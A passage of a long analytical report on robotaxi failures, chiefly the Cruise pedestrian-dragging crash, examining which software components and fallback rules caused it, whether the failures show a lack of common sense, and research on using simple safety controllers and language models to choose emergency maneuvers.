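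Experience could not have justified the rule either. Under the invented harm values used earlier for a city street, moving at once is reasonable only if fewer than 1 in 10,000 such collisions leave a person trapped. A company would need about 30,000 side impacts in a row with nobody trapped to show this with 95 percent confidence from experience alone. The federal review of Cruise's records found five collisions with pedestrians of any kind. Crash tests and simulations could supply more evidence, but only if they reproduced the ways people fall.

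Pulling over immediately after a side impact with a pedestrian was therefore a poor rule, even when the software identified the impact correctly. Pulling over is sensible once somebody has confirmed where the pedestrian is, for example if a remote assistant sees them standing on the sidewalk. The rule was better suited to scrapes with parked vehicles, where pulling over is usually harmless.

The rule, or something like it, may have been in use for a long time. Cruise's recall of the collision software covers versions produced from October 26, 2021 onward, so the subsystem existed before the 2022 server outages that left Cruise cars blocking the streets. This weakens the suggestion that criticism of those outages led Cruise to have its cars pull over after crashes, though Cruise could have changed the table later.

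### Stalls in which no car misread the street

During Cruise's server outages in 2022, many cars lost contact with the company and stopped. If the employees' messages about a server failure are right, the cars had correct information and responded to it as intended. They would have kept driving with a working server, and most would have kept moving under a rule that let them finish their trips without a connection. Even perfect perception would not have helped, because the existing rule would still have stopped them.

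The blackout of December 2025 is less clear-cut. The traffic signals were dark, and Waymo says its cars recognized this confidently in most contexts. If a fixed rule made them request confirmation anyway, better perception would not have helped. But if the requests came from a learned component's low confidence, a more confident component would have sent fewer of them and shortened the queue. Waymo has not published what triggers a request, so learned software may have contributed.

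The test also has to be applied to the whole fleet here. Changing the behavior of one Waymo car that evening would have removed one car from the queue and left the jam in place. The jam resulted from a policy that every car shared, combined with a limited number of staff to answer the cars' requests. An investigator who checked the cars one at a time could find that each had behaved acceptably.

The test cannot be applied to the Wuhan stall because police attributed it to a "system malfunction", which could mean a failed server, a software fault in each car or something else. Each would require changing a different link.

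### The bus that bent

Cruise traced an earlier crash to a prediction error. On March 23, 2023, one of its driverless cars in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. The bus had pulled out from a stop ahead of the car. As it moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one, and then the bus slowed down.

According to Cruise's blog post *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, the car had detected the front section earlier and recognized that the bus could bend, so it predicted that the rear section would follow the front section's expected path. It reacted to that prediction instead of the actual movement of the rear section directly ahead. It braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, damaging its own front fender. Nobody was injured.

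With a correct forecast, the car would presumably have braked in time. This result is simpler than the one for the dragging because no fallback maneuver played a part and Cruise mentioned no map error. Cruise came close to carrying out the test itself. According to its report on recall 23E-029, which covered 300 driving systems, the company introduced the flaw with a software release on January 12 and had installed a correction on every affected car by March 25. Cruise wrote in the blog post that the problem did not recur when it tested the new software.

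Cruise did not say whether the prediction error came from a learned model or a hand-written rule. Exponent describes the prediction model in Cruise's cars as an end-to-end deep-learning model, so the error may have come from training. But that description dates from after the October crash, and the assumption that the back of a bus follows the front is the kind of rule an engineer might write by hand.

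A rule to brake for any slowing object straight ahead, regardless of the forecast, could also have prevented this crash. But the case for blaming prediction here is much stronger than the case for blaming any single step in the October sequence. A forecast that a slowing bus will keep going is clearly wrong, while engineers can reasonably disagree about when a car should clear the lane.

In both crashes, one part of the software acted on an estimate from another part that current measurements did not support. The March estimate relied on the assumed movement of a bus section the software could no longer detect, and the October estimate relied on the old position of a woman it could barely detect. Such errors arise at the interfaces between components and can occur whether the components are learned or hand-written.

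### When a person supplies the wrong answer

Sometimes a person makes the mistake. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates serious transportation accidents. The car then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still extended. Six vehicles in all passed the stopped bus, and there was no crash.

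The car had stopped when it should and had sent a person the right question. It would presumably have waited if the answer had been correct. A rule that kept the car stopped while its sensors detected an extended stop arm might also have worked, but it would have let the software overrule a person, which is a bad idea when the software is wrong.

This matters for the proposal to hold a car still after a crash until remote staff release it. The agent in Michigan had a simple question about a large yellow vehicle with its signals on, and finding a person under a car through a camera is harder. A hold rule therefore reduces the danger from the car misreading its surroundings, but some danger remains because remote staff can give wrong answers.

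### Studies that sort failures by component

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) looks more generally at which components fail. Its 11 entries, taken from news reports, city documents and public hearings, describe badly chosen stops and other trouble between automated vehicles and people. The paper assigns each entry to perception, planning or control, and seven of them to two of these categories. Control appears in seven entries, planning in six and perception in five.

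These counts cannot show which component fails most often. Five of the 11 entries come from one California Assembly committee hearing in April 2024, one concerns a delivery robot, and some summarize many events. Tandon and colleagues call the collection a small sample, though they hoped to make it representative.

The labels are also open to question. The paper describes control as the stage that carries out a planned movement by steering, accelerating and braking, and it classifies the Cruise dragging under perception and control and the North Beach stall under control alone. As far as anyone has shown, the Cruise car's steering and brakes followed the software's commands on October 2. The decision to pull over belongs more naturally under planning. Cruise attributed the North Beach stall to an overloaded wireless network. Without access to logs, Tandon and colleagues could classify only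 what the cars appeared to do and could not identify which part of the system caused it. They also did not separate learned components from hand-written rules.

In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) examined the dragging in more detail. They turned ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI, into 159 audit questions and tried to answer them from the public record on Cruise. They could answer only 51, and in 50 of those they found a failure to meet the standard. The result is weak evidence of how Cruise usually worked, because investigators write about what went wrong and seldom record routine good practice.

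An assessor also assigned each finding to a main location. The findings clustered in company governance, perception, decision-making and human supervision, but Surve and colleagues did not publish how many fell into each. They put the lost pedestrian under perception, although their scheme has a separate layer for estimating the state of the surroundings, where one might expect an outdated object track to go. They acknowledge that another assessor might classify the evidence differently. Their method has one clear advantage over sorting by perception, planning and control, because it can include the decisions of managers and remote staff.

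Larger collections contain less detail about each event. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) analyzed reports from 2022 and 2023 of disengagements, in which test cars in California left automated mode. It used six categories, adding localization, prediction and general system problems to the usual three. Only 4 percent of the reports contained a distinct description of what had happened. On average, the human driver had initiated 86 percent of the disengagements, sometimes just to be careful, which means many may not have involved a failure.

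Anyone can read the code of open-source projects, but their records describe software repairs, not robotaxi failures in traffic. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) classifies the symptoms and root causes of the bugs behind 1,331 repairs to two such projects, Apollo and Autoware. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) summarizes an earlier study of 221 bugs in seven robotics systems, in which Timperley and colleagues found that failures often involved several communicating components even when engineers repaired them by changing a single file.

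Given that finding, a repair does not reliably identify the cause of a failure. Cruise fixed the dragging problem by updating its collision detection software. Changing that subsystem was enough to keep the car still, but the other subsystems involved may have been just as faulty.

Some researchers have automated the but-for test. A tool called ROCAS re-runs an accident in simulation while changing software settings and physical conditions to narrow down the causes. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lists it alongside DVCA and ARIEL. DVCA traces traffic violations in simulation to particular pieces of code. ARIEL detects and repairs failures caused by interference between separate driving features, which is the closest match to the Cruise case, where the collision detector and the pullover together caused harm. All such tools need the software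 and a scenario they can run, and outsiders have neither for the robotaxi failures.

### What outsiders cannot check

Because Cruise blacked out the response tables, the claim that a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop rests on Exponent's summary. Cruise also has not disclosed whether the impact-side estimate came from a learned model or a written procedure, so the question of which kind of component failed can't be fully answered. In the unredacted description, the system compares data with a threshold and then consults the latest object track. That sounds like a written procedure, but any of those steps could use a learned component.

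Cruise hired Exponent, which affects Exponent's choice of root cause more than its facts. Its engineers took the response table as given, so they traced the movement to a sensing problem in an unusual collision. That finding is milder for Cruise than concluding that the company had let its cars drive off by themselves after hitting people. Exponent also states that time limits kept it from evaluating every relevant aspect of the software.

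Koopman relies on the same redacted document and says he "optimistically" assumes the hidden passages do not contradict the visible ones. If those passages describe a rule for holding the car still that failed to operate that night, the last row of the first table would change from a missing rule to one that failed, and the criticism of Cruise's designers would also change.

Other robotaxi failures are even harder to examine. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) used 1,500 dashcam videos from cars with human drivers as its examples of driving failures, because no failure logs from driverless cars were public. Official crash reports are a limited substitute. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) notes that the crash reports it used had no category for how a pedestrian or cyclist was moving and left this to the written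 description.

Cruise's claim about its updated software resembles the but-for test, but without details of the update, it doesn't identify a single link. Replaying the recorded crash with a correct map label, then a correct object track, and then a different response table would show much more, but that requires Cruise's logs and software.

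## Do misfiring fallbacks show a lack of common sense?

The Cruise crash can also be read more simply, as a lack of common sense rather than a chain of faults. Any person would have known not to drive off. On this view, the misidentified side of impact and the mislabeled map are details, because no part of the software understood that the car had just run somebody over, and fixing one part at a time will not give it that understanding.

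Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A scripted fallback acts on a finite list of conditions.
2. Whether an action is safe can depend on facts that are not on the list.
3. People notice such facts because they understand what has happened.
4. Nothing short of that understanding can do the job well enough.

If all four premises hold, a driverless car cannot be safe without understanding. Some people would add that such understanding requires general intelligence, the ability to handle almost any unfamiliar problem. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, prominent critics of today's AI, have long argued that machines need common sense before anyone should trust them in open-ended situations.

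### Why the list is never complete

Cruise's crash protocol fits the description of a script that checks a finite list of conditions. As far as the unredacted text shows, the list did not include the possibility that someone was under the car.

AI researchers have known for decades that such lists leave things out, a difficulty they call the qualification problem. John McCarthy's 1980 paper *Circumscription* describes how his earlier proposal for a program with common sense led him to it. The program would store what it knew as sentences in a logical language and act when it could deduce that it should. Its rule for crossing a river by rowboat would work only if the oars and rowlocks were present, unbroken and the right size for each other. People could keep adding conditions until the rule was almost impossible to apply, and still think of more.

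McCarthy also imagines giving someone the puzzle about missionaries and cannibals who must cross a river in one small boat. The listener objects that the boat might leak or have no oars. When McCarthy rules those out, the listener suggests that a sea monster might swallow it. Most people assume that the boat works unless they hear otherwise.

Circumscription is McCarthy's formal method for making assumptions of this kind. It lets a program "jump to the conclusion" that the only objects with some property are those it can show to have it. If nothing in the program's facts counts as an obstacle to using the boat, the program concludes that there is none. This conclusion is a conjecture that a new fact can overturn, whereas in ordinary logic adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

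McCarthy writes that a program that has made a plan in this way can either carry it out immediately or first look for further facts that might change it. A robotaxi that has just hit something has the same two options. Cruise's software proceeded as if the objects it was tracking were the only ones that mattered, and the car moved off at once.

McCarthy thinks people have to jump to conclusions too. Drivers don't usually check under the car for a sleeping cat before pulling away from the curb. An incomplete list therefore doesn't distinguish machines from people. A more promising difference is that people can often tell when a routine assumption has become unsafe, for example when they feel a heavy bump under the wheels.

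Safety engineers deal with the same problem under another name. ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Koopman cites it when he attributes the Cruise crash to functional insufficiencies. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers can test a known hazard and redesign the car to handle it, but they can't write a test for one nobody has thought of. People in the field often call these "unknown unsafe" scenarios. Engineers search for them with road trials, varied simulations and studies of past crashes, and each one they find joins the known group.

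ISO 21448 requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but it doesn't require engineers to find every unknown hazard. People who write safety standards therefore already accept that their list of hazards is incomplete. It is still unclear whether engineers can keep the harm from the missing ones small without giving the car any understanding of its situation.

### How rare is an edge case?

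Engineers could accept an incomplete list if the missing entries almost never mattered. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, apparently reasoned this way. According to Quinn Emanuel, he called the crash an extremely rare event and an "edge case".

But rare events add up. Suppose 1,000 different situations can each make a fallback do harm, and each occurs once in a billion miles. A fleet will meet one of them every million miles on average. If engineers write a correct rule for 100 of them, the fleet will still meet one of the other 900 about every 1.1 million miles. Investigators would find an extraordinary coincidence behind each crash, and the company could truthfully call every one an edge case, but people would still get hurt at nearly the same rate.

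How rare a crash seems also depends on how one describes it. Drivers very rarely hit a pedestrian, carry her on the roof for more than a second and throw her in front of a robotaxi, but it is less unusual for a car to hit something that may be a person and then lose track of it. The second description matters for deciding whether to move. Koopman suggests that the woman might have ended up in front of the Cruise car in a more ordinary way, by running back toward the sidewalk if she had noticed the Nissan coming.

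Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" about a different issue. Luu reproduces the messages two executives exchanged after briefing California's DMV on October 3. Alicia Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, complained that the officials seemed to expect the car to predict another driver's hit-and-run and brake for it. Prashanthi Raman, who worked in government affairs, replied that they tended to ask "insane hypotheticals". Fenrick agreed, then said her "bigger concern" was that no regulator had realized the car had moved after rolling over the pedestrian.

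The two executives were therefore rejecting the idea that the car should have anticipated the first collision, not claiming that nobody could have foreseen the dragging. Even that objection is weak, because the car's own forecasts were consistent with the first collision. Koopman warns that developers' personal sense of which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

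His criticism complicates the argument about common sense. If the danger was foreseeable, an engineer could have written a rule for it, and the car would have needed no general intelligence to follow that rule. The case for a machine that can understand new situations is stronger if the danger was unforeseeable, but then Cruise's engineers are less to blame. The evidence on the dragging suggests the danger was foreseeable, since Cruise had already prepared a response to hitting a pedestrian.

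### What people noticed

People made the inference that the software missed. On the afternoon of October 3, some Cruise employees met officials from San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments and played them the full video of the crash. One of the employees had never seen it before. Quinn Emanuel reports that this employee's reaction when the car started moving again was "There's a person under there." The employee did not recall seeing the dragging itself, but could tell the woman was there because she had gone under the car and had not come out.

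Matthew Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, had worked this out from less evidence at 3:45 that morning. He noticed in the remote assistance data that the car had stopped beside the Nissan and then driven on for one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was underneath at the time. Wood believed so because the car's video could be seen "moving vertically", according to Luu. He made that inference without having been given a rule that a bouncing picture may mean a person is under the wheels.

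But other people missed the dragging. Raman had watched the full video that morning with an adviser to the mayor. She told Quinn Emanuel that she saw the car move again but did not notice that it was dragging the woman. The adviser also noticed the movement but did not ask about the pedestrian. The DMV's officials left their own briefing unaware that the car had moved again, probably in part because of the poor connection. Some Cruise participants also recalled officials looking away in shock.

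The fire department official who did spot the second movement asked to see the video again, and Cruise played it up to six times. Koopman points out that the city's emergency responders regularly analyze crashes, and that the public did not realize from photographs of the scene that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

So people can notice facts that nobody put on a list, but they do it unreliably. A clear view, time to look and some experience of crashes all help. A driver in the car would have had less time than these viewers, but would also have felt the impact. Exponent's alert driver, who would have stopped to investigate, needed to know only that the car had hit something, not exactly what had happened to the woman.

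### Three ways to lack context

To say that the car "lacked context" can mean three different things:

- The software has no representation of the person. Nothing in its working data stands for her.
- The software has a representation, but the part that makes the decision doesn't consult it.
- The part that makes the decision has the information, but no rule gives it any effect.

Suppose a security guard shuts off the power to an office building at ten every night, and one night a visitor is still in the elevator. The guard might not know anyone is there. He might have a list of late visitors in a drawer but never check it. Or he might read the list but have instructions to shut off the power at ten regardless. The visitor gets stuck in all three cases. Better cameras would help in the first case, a habit of checking the list would help in the second, and the guard needs different instructions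 in the third.

The case of the pedestrian's legs shows how hard it can be to tell whether software lacked information or failed to use it. One of Exponent's images from the left-side camera, taken about 3.4 seconds after contact, shows a leg around the left rear wheel. But the planning software can't use an image until the perception software has picked out an object in it. When the legs were in view, the software briefly detected something there, but the detection lapsed without becoming an object track.

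Koopman infers that Cruise had not trained its software on images of legs sticking out from under a car. If so, the car mainly lacked a representation of that sight, and engineers could have added one by photographing dummies under cars and retraining the network. The software would then have recognized more, but the retraining would not have given it a general understanding of accidents.

But recognizing the legs might not have been enough. The collision system relied on tracks from before contact, so a later detection could not have corrected the error about which side was hit unless engineers had connected the system to the camera. The car might also have had no rule for a leg beside its rear wheel, since software that brakes for obstacles mostly has to handle what is ahead. Cruise blacked out the passages that could settle this.

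The legs were one of several clues. The next table lists what the software did with each, according to Exponent, and what would have made the clue useful.

| Clue | What the software did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The Nissan and the pedestrian were on converging paths | Compared each path with the car's own route | A comparison of the two paths with each other |
| It had tracked a pedestrian nearby for about 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her | Used only the latest track to locate the impact | Use of the earlier record |
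| The car had hit a possible person | Chose a pullover because it recorded a side impact | A rule that considers where the person could be now |
| Her legs were in a camera's view | Detected them briefly | A lasting track, and a rule that uses it |
| One wheel turned differently from the others | Entered a degraded state | A way to treat a trapped person as a possible cause |

In most rows, the software already had useful information, but its engineers had not designed it to use that information in the decision. Only the row about the legs is mainly a recognition problem. How the car labeled the object underneath it made no difference to its choice of maneuver, although Jeff Bleich, Cruise's chief legal officer, summed up the DMV's main concern as the car's failure to distinguish a person from another object.

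Koopman writes that the software "essentially forgot" it had hit a pedestrian, and that it apparently had no way to represent the results of a collision between two other road users. He suggests that the software should keep allowing for people it has recently stopped tracking. That is a modest fix for a failure that the word "forgot" makes sound like a mental lapse.

Simple arithmetic could do part of this. The car last recognized the woman as a pedestrian about 2.1 seconds before it moved off. If she could travel at no more than 30 feet per second, roughly the Nissan's speed, she was still within about 64 feet of where the car had last placed her. That area included the space under the car. A program could calculate this and hold the car still without any concept of an accident. On a crowded street the area would often be too large for this rule to be practical, so engineers would have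 to combine it with other evidence, such as the car having just hit something.

### What a blunt rule can do

In the first moments after the crash, the car could have responded safely without understanding what had happened. A rule to stay still after touching anything that might be a person would have prevented the dragging, and the car already had the information it needed to apply that rule.

The idea behind the rule is common sense. During Cruise's October 3 briefing for NHTSA, someone remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. Participants disagree about whether Wood or a regulator said it first, and Quinn Emanuel thinks it was probably about keeping the car in place for the rescue. In any case, people who understood the danger could put it in one sentence, and an engineer could have turned that sentence into an instruction. The car would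 not have needed common sense to follow it.

McCarthy's problem also applies to this rule, since staying still can be deadly on a rail crossing. Engineers cannot list every exception to "stay" or to "pull over". But they can choose which omissions to risk, and after a collision with a pedestrian on a city street, blocking a lane is less dangerous than pulling over.

Information sent to the car can also replace understanding. Waymo introduced a blackout marker that lets a person alert its cars to a citywide power failure, so the cars don't have to infer it.

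In both examples, a person supplies the understanding, either by writing a rule beforehand or by sending information during the event. The same is true of the proposal to hold a car until remote staff confirm that it may move. So the reply that a blunt rule needs no understanding is true of the car, but the service as a whole still needs someone to look at the street and decide when the car can leave.

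Koopman argues that a safety driver in the seat could have prevented the dragging and would probably have prevented or eased many of the mass stalls. He thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, seemingly for business and publicity reasons. He also warns that without a safety driver, a car has many chances to make a disastrous decision in messy situations its designers considered unforeseeable. His argument supports keeping people involved while the technology is immature, but it doesn't establish whether a future car would need general intelligence to operate without them.

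### Human drivers who do worse

Defenders of driverless cars can point out that human understanding doesn't guarantee good behavior. According to Luu, the police report on the crash cited both the pedestrian and the Nissan's driver, who had fled, for violations and found the driver "most at fault". When Koopman wrote about the crash in 2024, the driver had not been caught.

On the morning after the crash, Vogt suggested simulating what the Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place. Gil West, the chief operating officer, replied that he suspected it would have stopped without hitting the pedestrian. That is plausible, since the car had tracked her well until the crash. But the comparison is about avoiding a pedestrian in plain view, and the fallback failed after a collision.

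A robotaxi can be safer overall than a human driver and still behave worse after an impact. Suppose, using invented numbers, that over the same number of miles human drivers hit 50 pedestrians and drag one, while robotaxis hit 20 and drag four. The robotaxis hit fewer people, but each person they hit is ten times as likely to be dragged (4 in 20 versus 1 in 50). A real comparison would need to count draggings separately, because hit-and-run totals also include many drivers who left without dragging anyone.

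It would also need to record why each person drove on. Some drivers flee because they understand what they have done and fear the consequences. They are unwilling to help, which is a different fault from the one people see in the Cruise car. A driver who feels a bump, takes it for debris and keeps going is a much closer parallel. The Nissan's driver swerved and braked after hitting the woman, which suggests the driver knew something had happened, so this case is little evidence about drivers who fail to notice.

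Even a long list of cases of human drivers dragging people would answer only part of the argument, because it would show that common sense is not enough to make a driver safe, while the argument claims that a driver cannot be safe without it. The blunt rule is better evidence against that claim, because a machine with no understanding could have followed it and avoided this particular harm.

### What follows from a misfire

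The crash shows that Cruise's software let the car move without reliable information about where the person it had hit was. Cruise's engineers had not designed the software to use several helpful clues when making that decision. They could have fixed this with ordinary engineering, and calling it a lack of common sense risks making a correctable design choice look like a limit of the technology.

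The conclusion is weaker for scripts in general. Every scripted car will eventually encounter a situation its script doesn't cover. The harm then depends on what the car does by default and whether it can detect that its information is poor. A script can also hand the decision to someone better informed, if one is available in time.

A misfiring fallback doesn't show that driverless cars need general intelligence. Researchers once listed coping with unexpected circumstances among the "AI-complete" problems, which they suspected only a machine with general intelligence could solve. Computer vision was on the same list, and Cruise's software, which had no general intelligence, recognized the woman while she was still on the sidewalk. It then failed to recognize her legs under the car, so specialized software had solved only part of the problem, and one crash can't show how much of the rest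 it could solve.

A better test would be to track the rate of harmful misfires over many millions of miles as engineers fix the causes they find. If the rate fell to a level the public could accept, specialized repairs and human help would have been enough. If new kinds of failure kept replacing the old ones at about the same rate, the case for a car that can interpret unfamiliar situations by itself would be much stronger.

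## Fallbacks that reason about the scene

Large language models are trained on a great deal of writing about road accidents, including accounts of people trapped under cars. Engineers have begun using these models to interpret the scene and choose a robot's emergency response, instead of relying on a fixed table like Cruise's. This goes against the older safety engineering principle that a machine's emergency system should be its simplest part.

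### Why engineers like a simple fallback

The computer scientist Lui Sha argued for that principle in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes Sha's design, the Simplex architecture, as combining two control systems. One performs well but is too complex to trust fully, and the other is simple enough to check. By switching between them, the machine keeps the safety of the simple system and gains the abilities of the complex one. Foo, in slides with the same title as the paper, summarizes Sha's conclusion that a simple, reliable core improves reliability more dependably than a variety of different components.

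Suppose, for example, that a car is approaching a wall at 30 mph, or 44 feet per second, and its brakes slow it by 16 feet per second every second. It needs about 60 feet to stop. If the safety software checks the gap ten times a second, the car travels about 4 feet between checks. A neural network can control the car without restriction at that speed, provided that simple braking software takes over before the gap shrinks to 65 feet. Engineers then have to verify only the brakes, the distance measurement and a line of arithmetic, not the network.

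In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues use the term "recoverable region" for the conditions under which the simple controller can guarantee recovery. In the example, that region is every gap longer than 65 feet.

The guarantee depends on the distance measurement. If the sensors place the wall 50 feet too far away, the braking software takes over too late. The car must also move as the engineers assumed. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that physical damage can change how a machine behaves, so that the original Simplex design no longer works, and they propose a version to cope with this. Finally, the simple controller must aim for a safe state, and stopping, which is safe in front of a wall, isn't safe on a rail crossing.

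Cruise's collision response resembled this design because a prepared maneuver took over after the impact. But the software wrongly located the woman, and no route to the roadside was safe while she was under the car. Even a correct proof that the car could steer to the curb and brake there would not have protected her.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) makes a similar assumption for robots in general. It describes a robot that tries four fallbacks in order: brake, reverse a short way, search for a new plan, and call a human. The paper treats braking as always available because engineers verify it beforehand for every state in which the robot may operate. That works only if their description of those states includes everything that matters. Reversing could injure somebody the robot has just run over. The paper also asks engineers to report how often a robot uses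 each fallback, because one that stops constantly may be safe but useless.

Simple checks can also approve a bad plan. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that conventional safety checks in simulated highway driving did not detect faulty high-level commands, because a vehicle can avoid every collision and still be unable to complete its trip. A robotaxi waiting at a dark traffic signal would also pass such checks.

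Brettin and colleagues suggest equipping a car to perceive its surroundings and choose the least risky path. Researchers have tried this with language models, and their first problem was that the models are slow.

### Giving a slow model time to answer

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built an early system of this kind, called AESOP, for a delivery drone. It works as follows:

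1. An object detector turns the camera image into a short written description.
2. A small language model converts the description into a list of numbers called an embedding. The software compares this with embeddings from earlier, uneventful flights and raises an alarm if nothing similar turns up.
3. A large language model reads the description and a list of prepared fallbacks, such as landing in a field. It decides whether to carry on or which fallback to use.
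4. Until the answer arrives, the planning software keeps the drone on a path from which it can still reach every fallback on the list. This usually makes the drone slow down.

In all 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the landing area that the language model chose. It did so in 23 percent of scenarios with a planner that ignored the time the model took to respond, and in 15 percent with one that started planning only after the danger appeared. These figures show the value of keeping the possible landing areas within reach until the model chooses one, but they don't measure whether it chose well, because reaching a badly chosen field would also count as a success.

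Sinha and colleagues tested the model's judgment separately, using written descriptions of what an air taxi might encounter. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89 percent of the dangerous cases and 10 percent of the harmless ones.

They also flew a real drone. It diverted when another drone occupied its landing spot, and it landed normally after the language model classified an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground as harmless. The alarm stage took about 0.05 seconds on the onboard computer. Responses over the network averaged 3.1 seconds from GPT-3.5 and 18.9 seconds from GPT-4, but the simulation had allowed 1.5 seconds.

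For cars, Sinha and colleagues tested only the alarm, on simulated street scenes with oddities such as a stop sign printed on a billboard. The best version caught 95 percent of the oddities and raised false alarms in 5 percent of ordinary scenes, but it was given a perfect list of the objects in view. Another version worked directly from camera images. Its false alarms rose from 5 to 57 percent when its stored examples left out the routes where the oddities appeared, because unfamiliar scenery also triggered the alarm.

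### Preparing the answer in advance

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone system that does most of its slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. While the drone flies normally, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, looks for places that fit a description such as "empty flat roofs". Another model lists possible dangers in the surroundings, such as fire or people nearby. The software stores both the places and the dangers.

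When an alarm sounds, the software compares the objects along each possible path with the list of dangers and plans a route to one of the stored places. This takes about 1.3 seconds, whereas finding the places takes almost 6 seconds and listing the dangers can take more than 15. The comparison can also detect combinations of objects. On a four-legged robot, the software flagged a person standing on a ladder but not a person or a ladder separately.

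In simulation, the drone found and followed a safe route to a roof more than 90 percent of the time. An adapted version of AESOP sometimes flew to roofs with people or a fire truck on them. Another system kept its distance from every object and often found nowhere to land. A real drone chose a roof garden over a burning building and a rooftop parking lot, although it relied on motion capture to know its position.

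The method can't yet plan a merge into moving traffic because its stored places must stay fixed. Ganai and colleagues also leave robots that are already in a collision to future work. Their method might have helped a Cruise car find a good place to park after a sensor fault, but it was not designed for the seconds after the car ran somebody over.

### Choosing from pictures

In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) gave a similar task to vision-language models on a small autonomous boat. The software draws numbered paths on the camera image, all of them over open water, and the model picks one or holds the boat in position. A human operator can take over at any time.

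Christensen and colleagues tested models on 40 harbor scenes with diver flags, people in the water, fires or warning signs. They edited the fires and signs into real photographs. At least 11 people marked the acceptable choices in each scene. The best model, a version of GPT-5, made an acceptable choice in 68 percent of the scenes after about 16 seconds. Holding position was acceptable in 45 percent. With only 40 scenes, the margins of error overlap (52 to 80 percent for the model and 31 to 60 percent for holding position), so the model's advantage is likely but not firmly established.

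The models were better at describing danger than at choosing a path, and they did worst where people were hardest to see. Many of the weakest quarter of all the models' answers concerned diver flags and people in the water, and very few concerned fires. A model sometimes mistook a person for a buoy and still gave sensible-sounding advice to slow down and keep clear.

On the water, the boat completed all five test runs with a diver flag, but the researchers triggered each alarm by hand and the model took about 30 seconds to respond. A robotaxi would usually have to respond faster than a boat drifting in a harbor.

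### A learned driver with a fixed check

*AutoAgent0* (2026) applies the idea to cars, though only in simulation. A single neural network turns sensor data into a planned path. Separate software builds its own picture of the scene, partly by comparing camera and lidar data. A fixed set of rules then checks each planned path for collisions, lane position and progress.

If no path passes, a vision-language model uses the front camera's image to select a maneuver, such as braking, creeping forward, steering around an obstacle or reversing. The system converts that choice into a path using ordinary geometry and checks it against the same rules. If the path fails, the model receives the reasons and tries again. The main experiments used Claude Opus 5 from the AI company Anthropic.

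The next table shows how each part affected one of the learned drivers on a set of unusual road situations.

| Version | Successful trips | Collisions per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With fixed rules that check each path | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With the rules and a corrected picture of the scene | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With the rules, the corrected picture and model-chosen maneuvers | 83.4% | 0.145 |
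| The full system, given perfect knowledge of the scene | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The fixed rules alone prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions, so even a fully learned driving system benefits from a hand-written safety layer. The version with the fewest collisions braked or stopped when no path passed the check, without using the model to choose a maneuver.

Adding the model's choices got more cars to their destinations but nearly tripled the collisions, because getting past an obstacle is riskier than stopping behind it. The added risk may be acceptable for clearing a blocked street, but it would be unacceptable when the car has just hit a pedestrian.

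*AutoAgent0* also compares the system with an adapted version of AESOP on 160 of the routes. The adapted AESOP lowered the learned driver's success rate from 63.8 to 48.8 percent, possibly by interrupting it too often, while the new system raised it to 83.8 percent. The size of the gap is uncertain because each route was run only once and the new system's developers adapted AESOP themselves. AESOP's success rate rose to 61.3 percent when it used the new system's list of maneuvers, which suggests that the available maneuvers matter as well as the choice among them.

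The experiments included two other current models. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 sometimes misjudged motion, but they corrected themselves after a rejection and acted more cautiously under uncertainty. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, more often reported things that weren't there and described the same scene differently from moment to moment. All three still completed more trips than the version without model-chosen maneuvers.

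Two other experiments support a limited role for such models. *VLM-VPI* (2026) reports that a system using vision-language reasoning avoided the closest near misses with pedestrians that occurred under a rule-based system. However, one of its comparisons covers only encounters in which the software had correctly judged that the pedestrian would not yield. *Vision and Language* (2026) tested a fast way of matching road images with written descriptions of hazards and recommends it for flagging possible risks, but not as a standalone detector. The paper also concludes that planning software needs road users' positions and movements, not just a general impression of the scene.

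### Too slow for 5th Street?

The Cruise car moved off 1.83 seconds after hitting the pedestrian. Ganai and colleagues' method could have produced a route in that time if it had already identified the right places to go and dangers to avoid. On average, GPT-3.5's answer would have arrived more than a second after the car started moving. The answer from the version of GPT-5 that did best on the boat would have arrived about seven seconds after the dragging ended.

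One remedy is a faster model. Before the car drives, *LSRE* (2025) uses a large vision-language model to train a small program to recognize six kinds of hazard. The small program then runs on its own in under 0.1 seconds, with accuracy close to the large model's. But it only detects danger, and choosing a fallback is left to future work. It also has to learn each kind of hazard in advance, so the list of hazards can again be incomplete.

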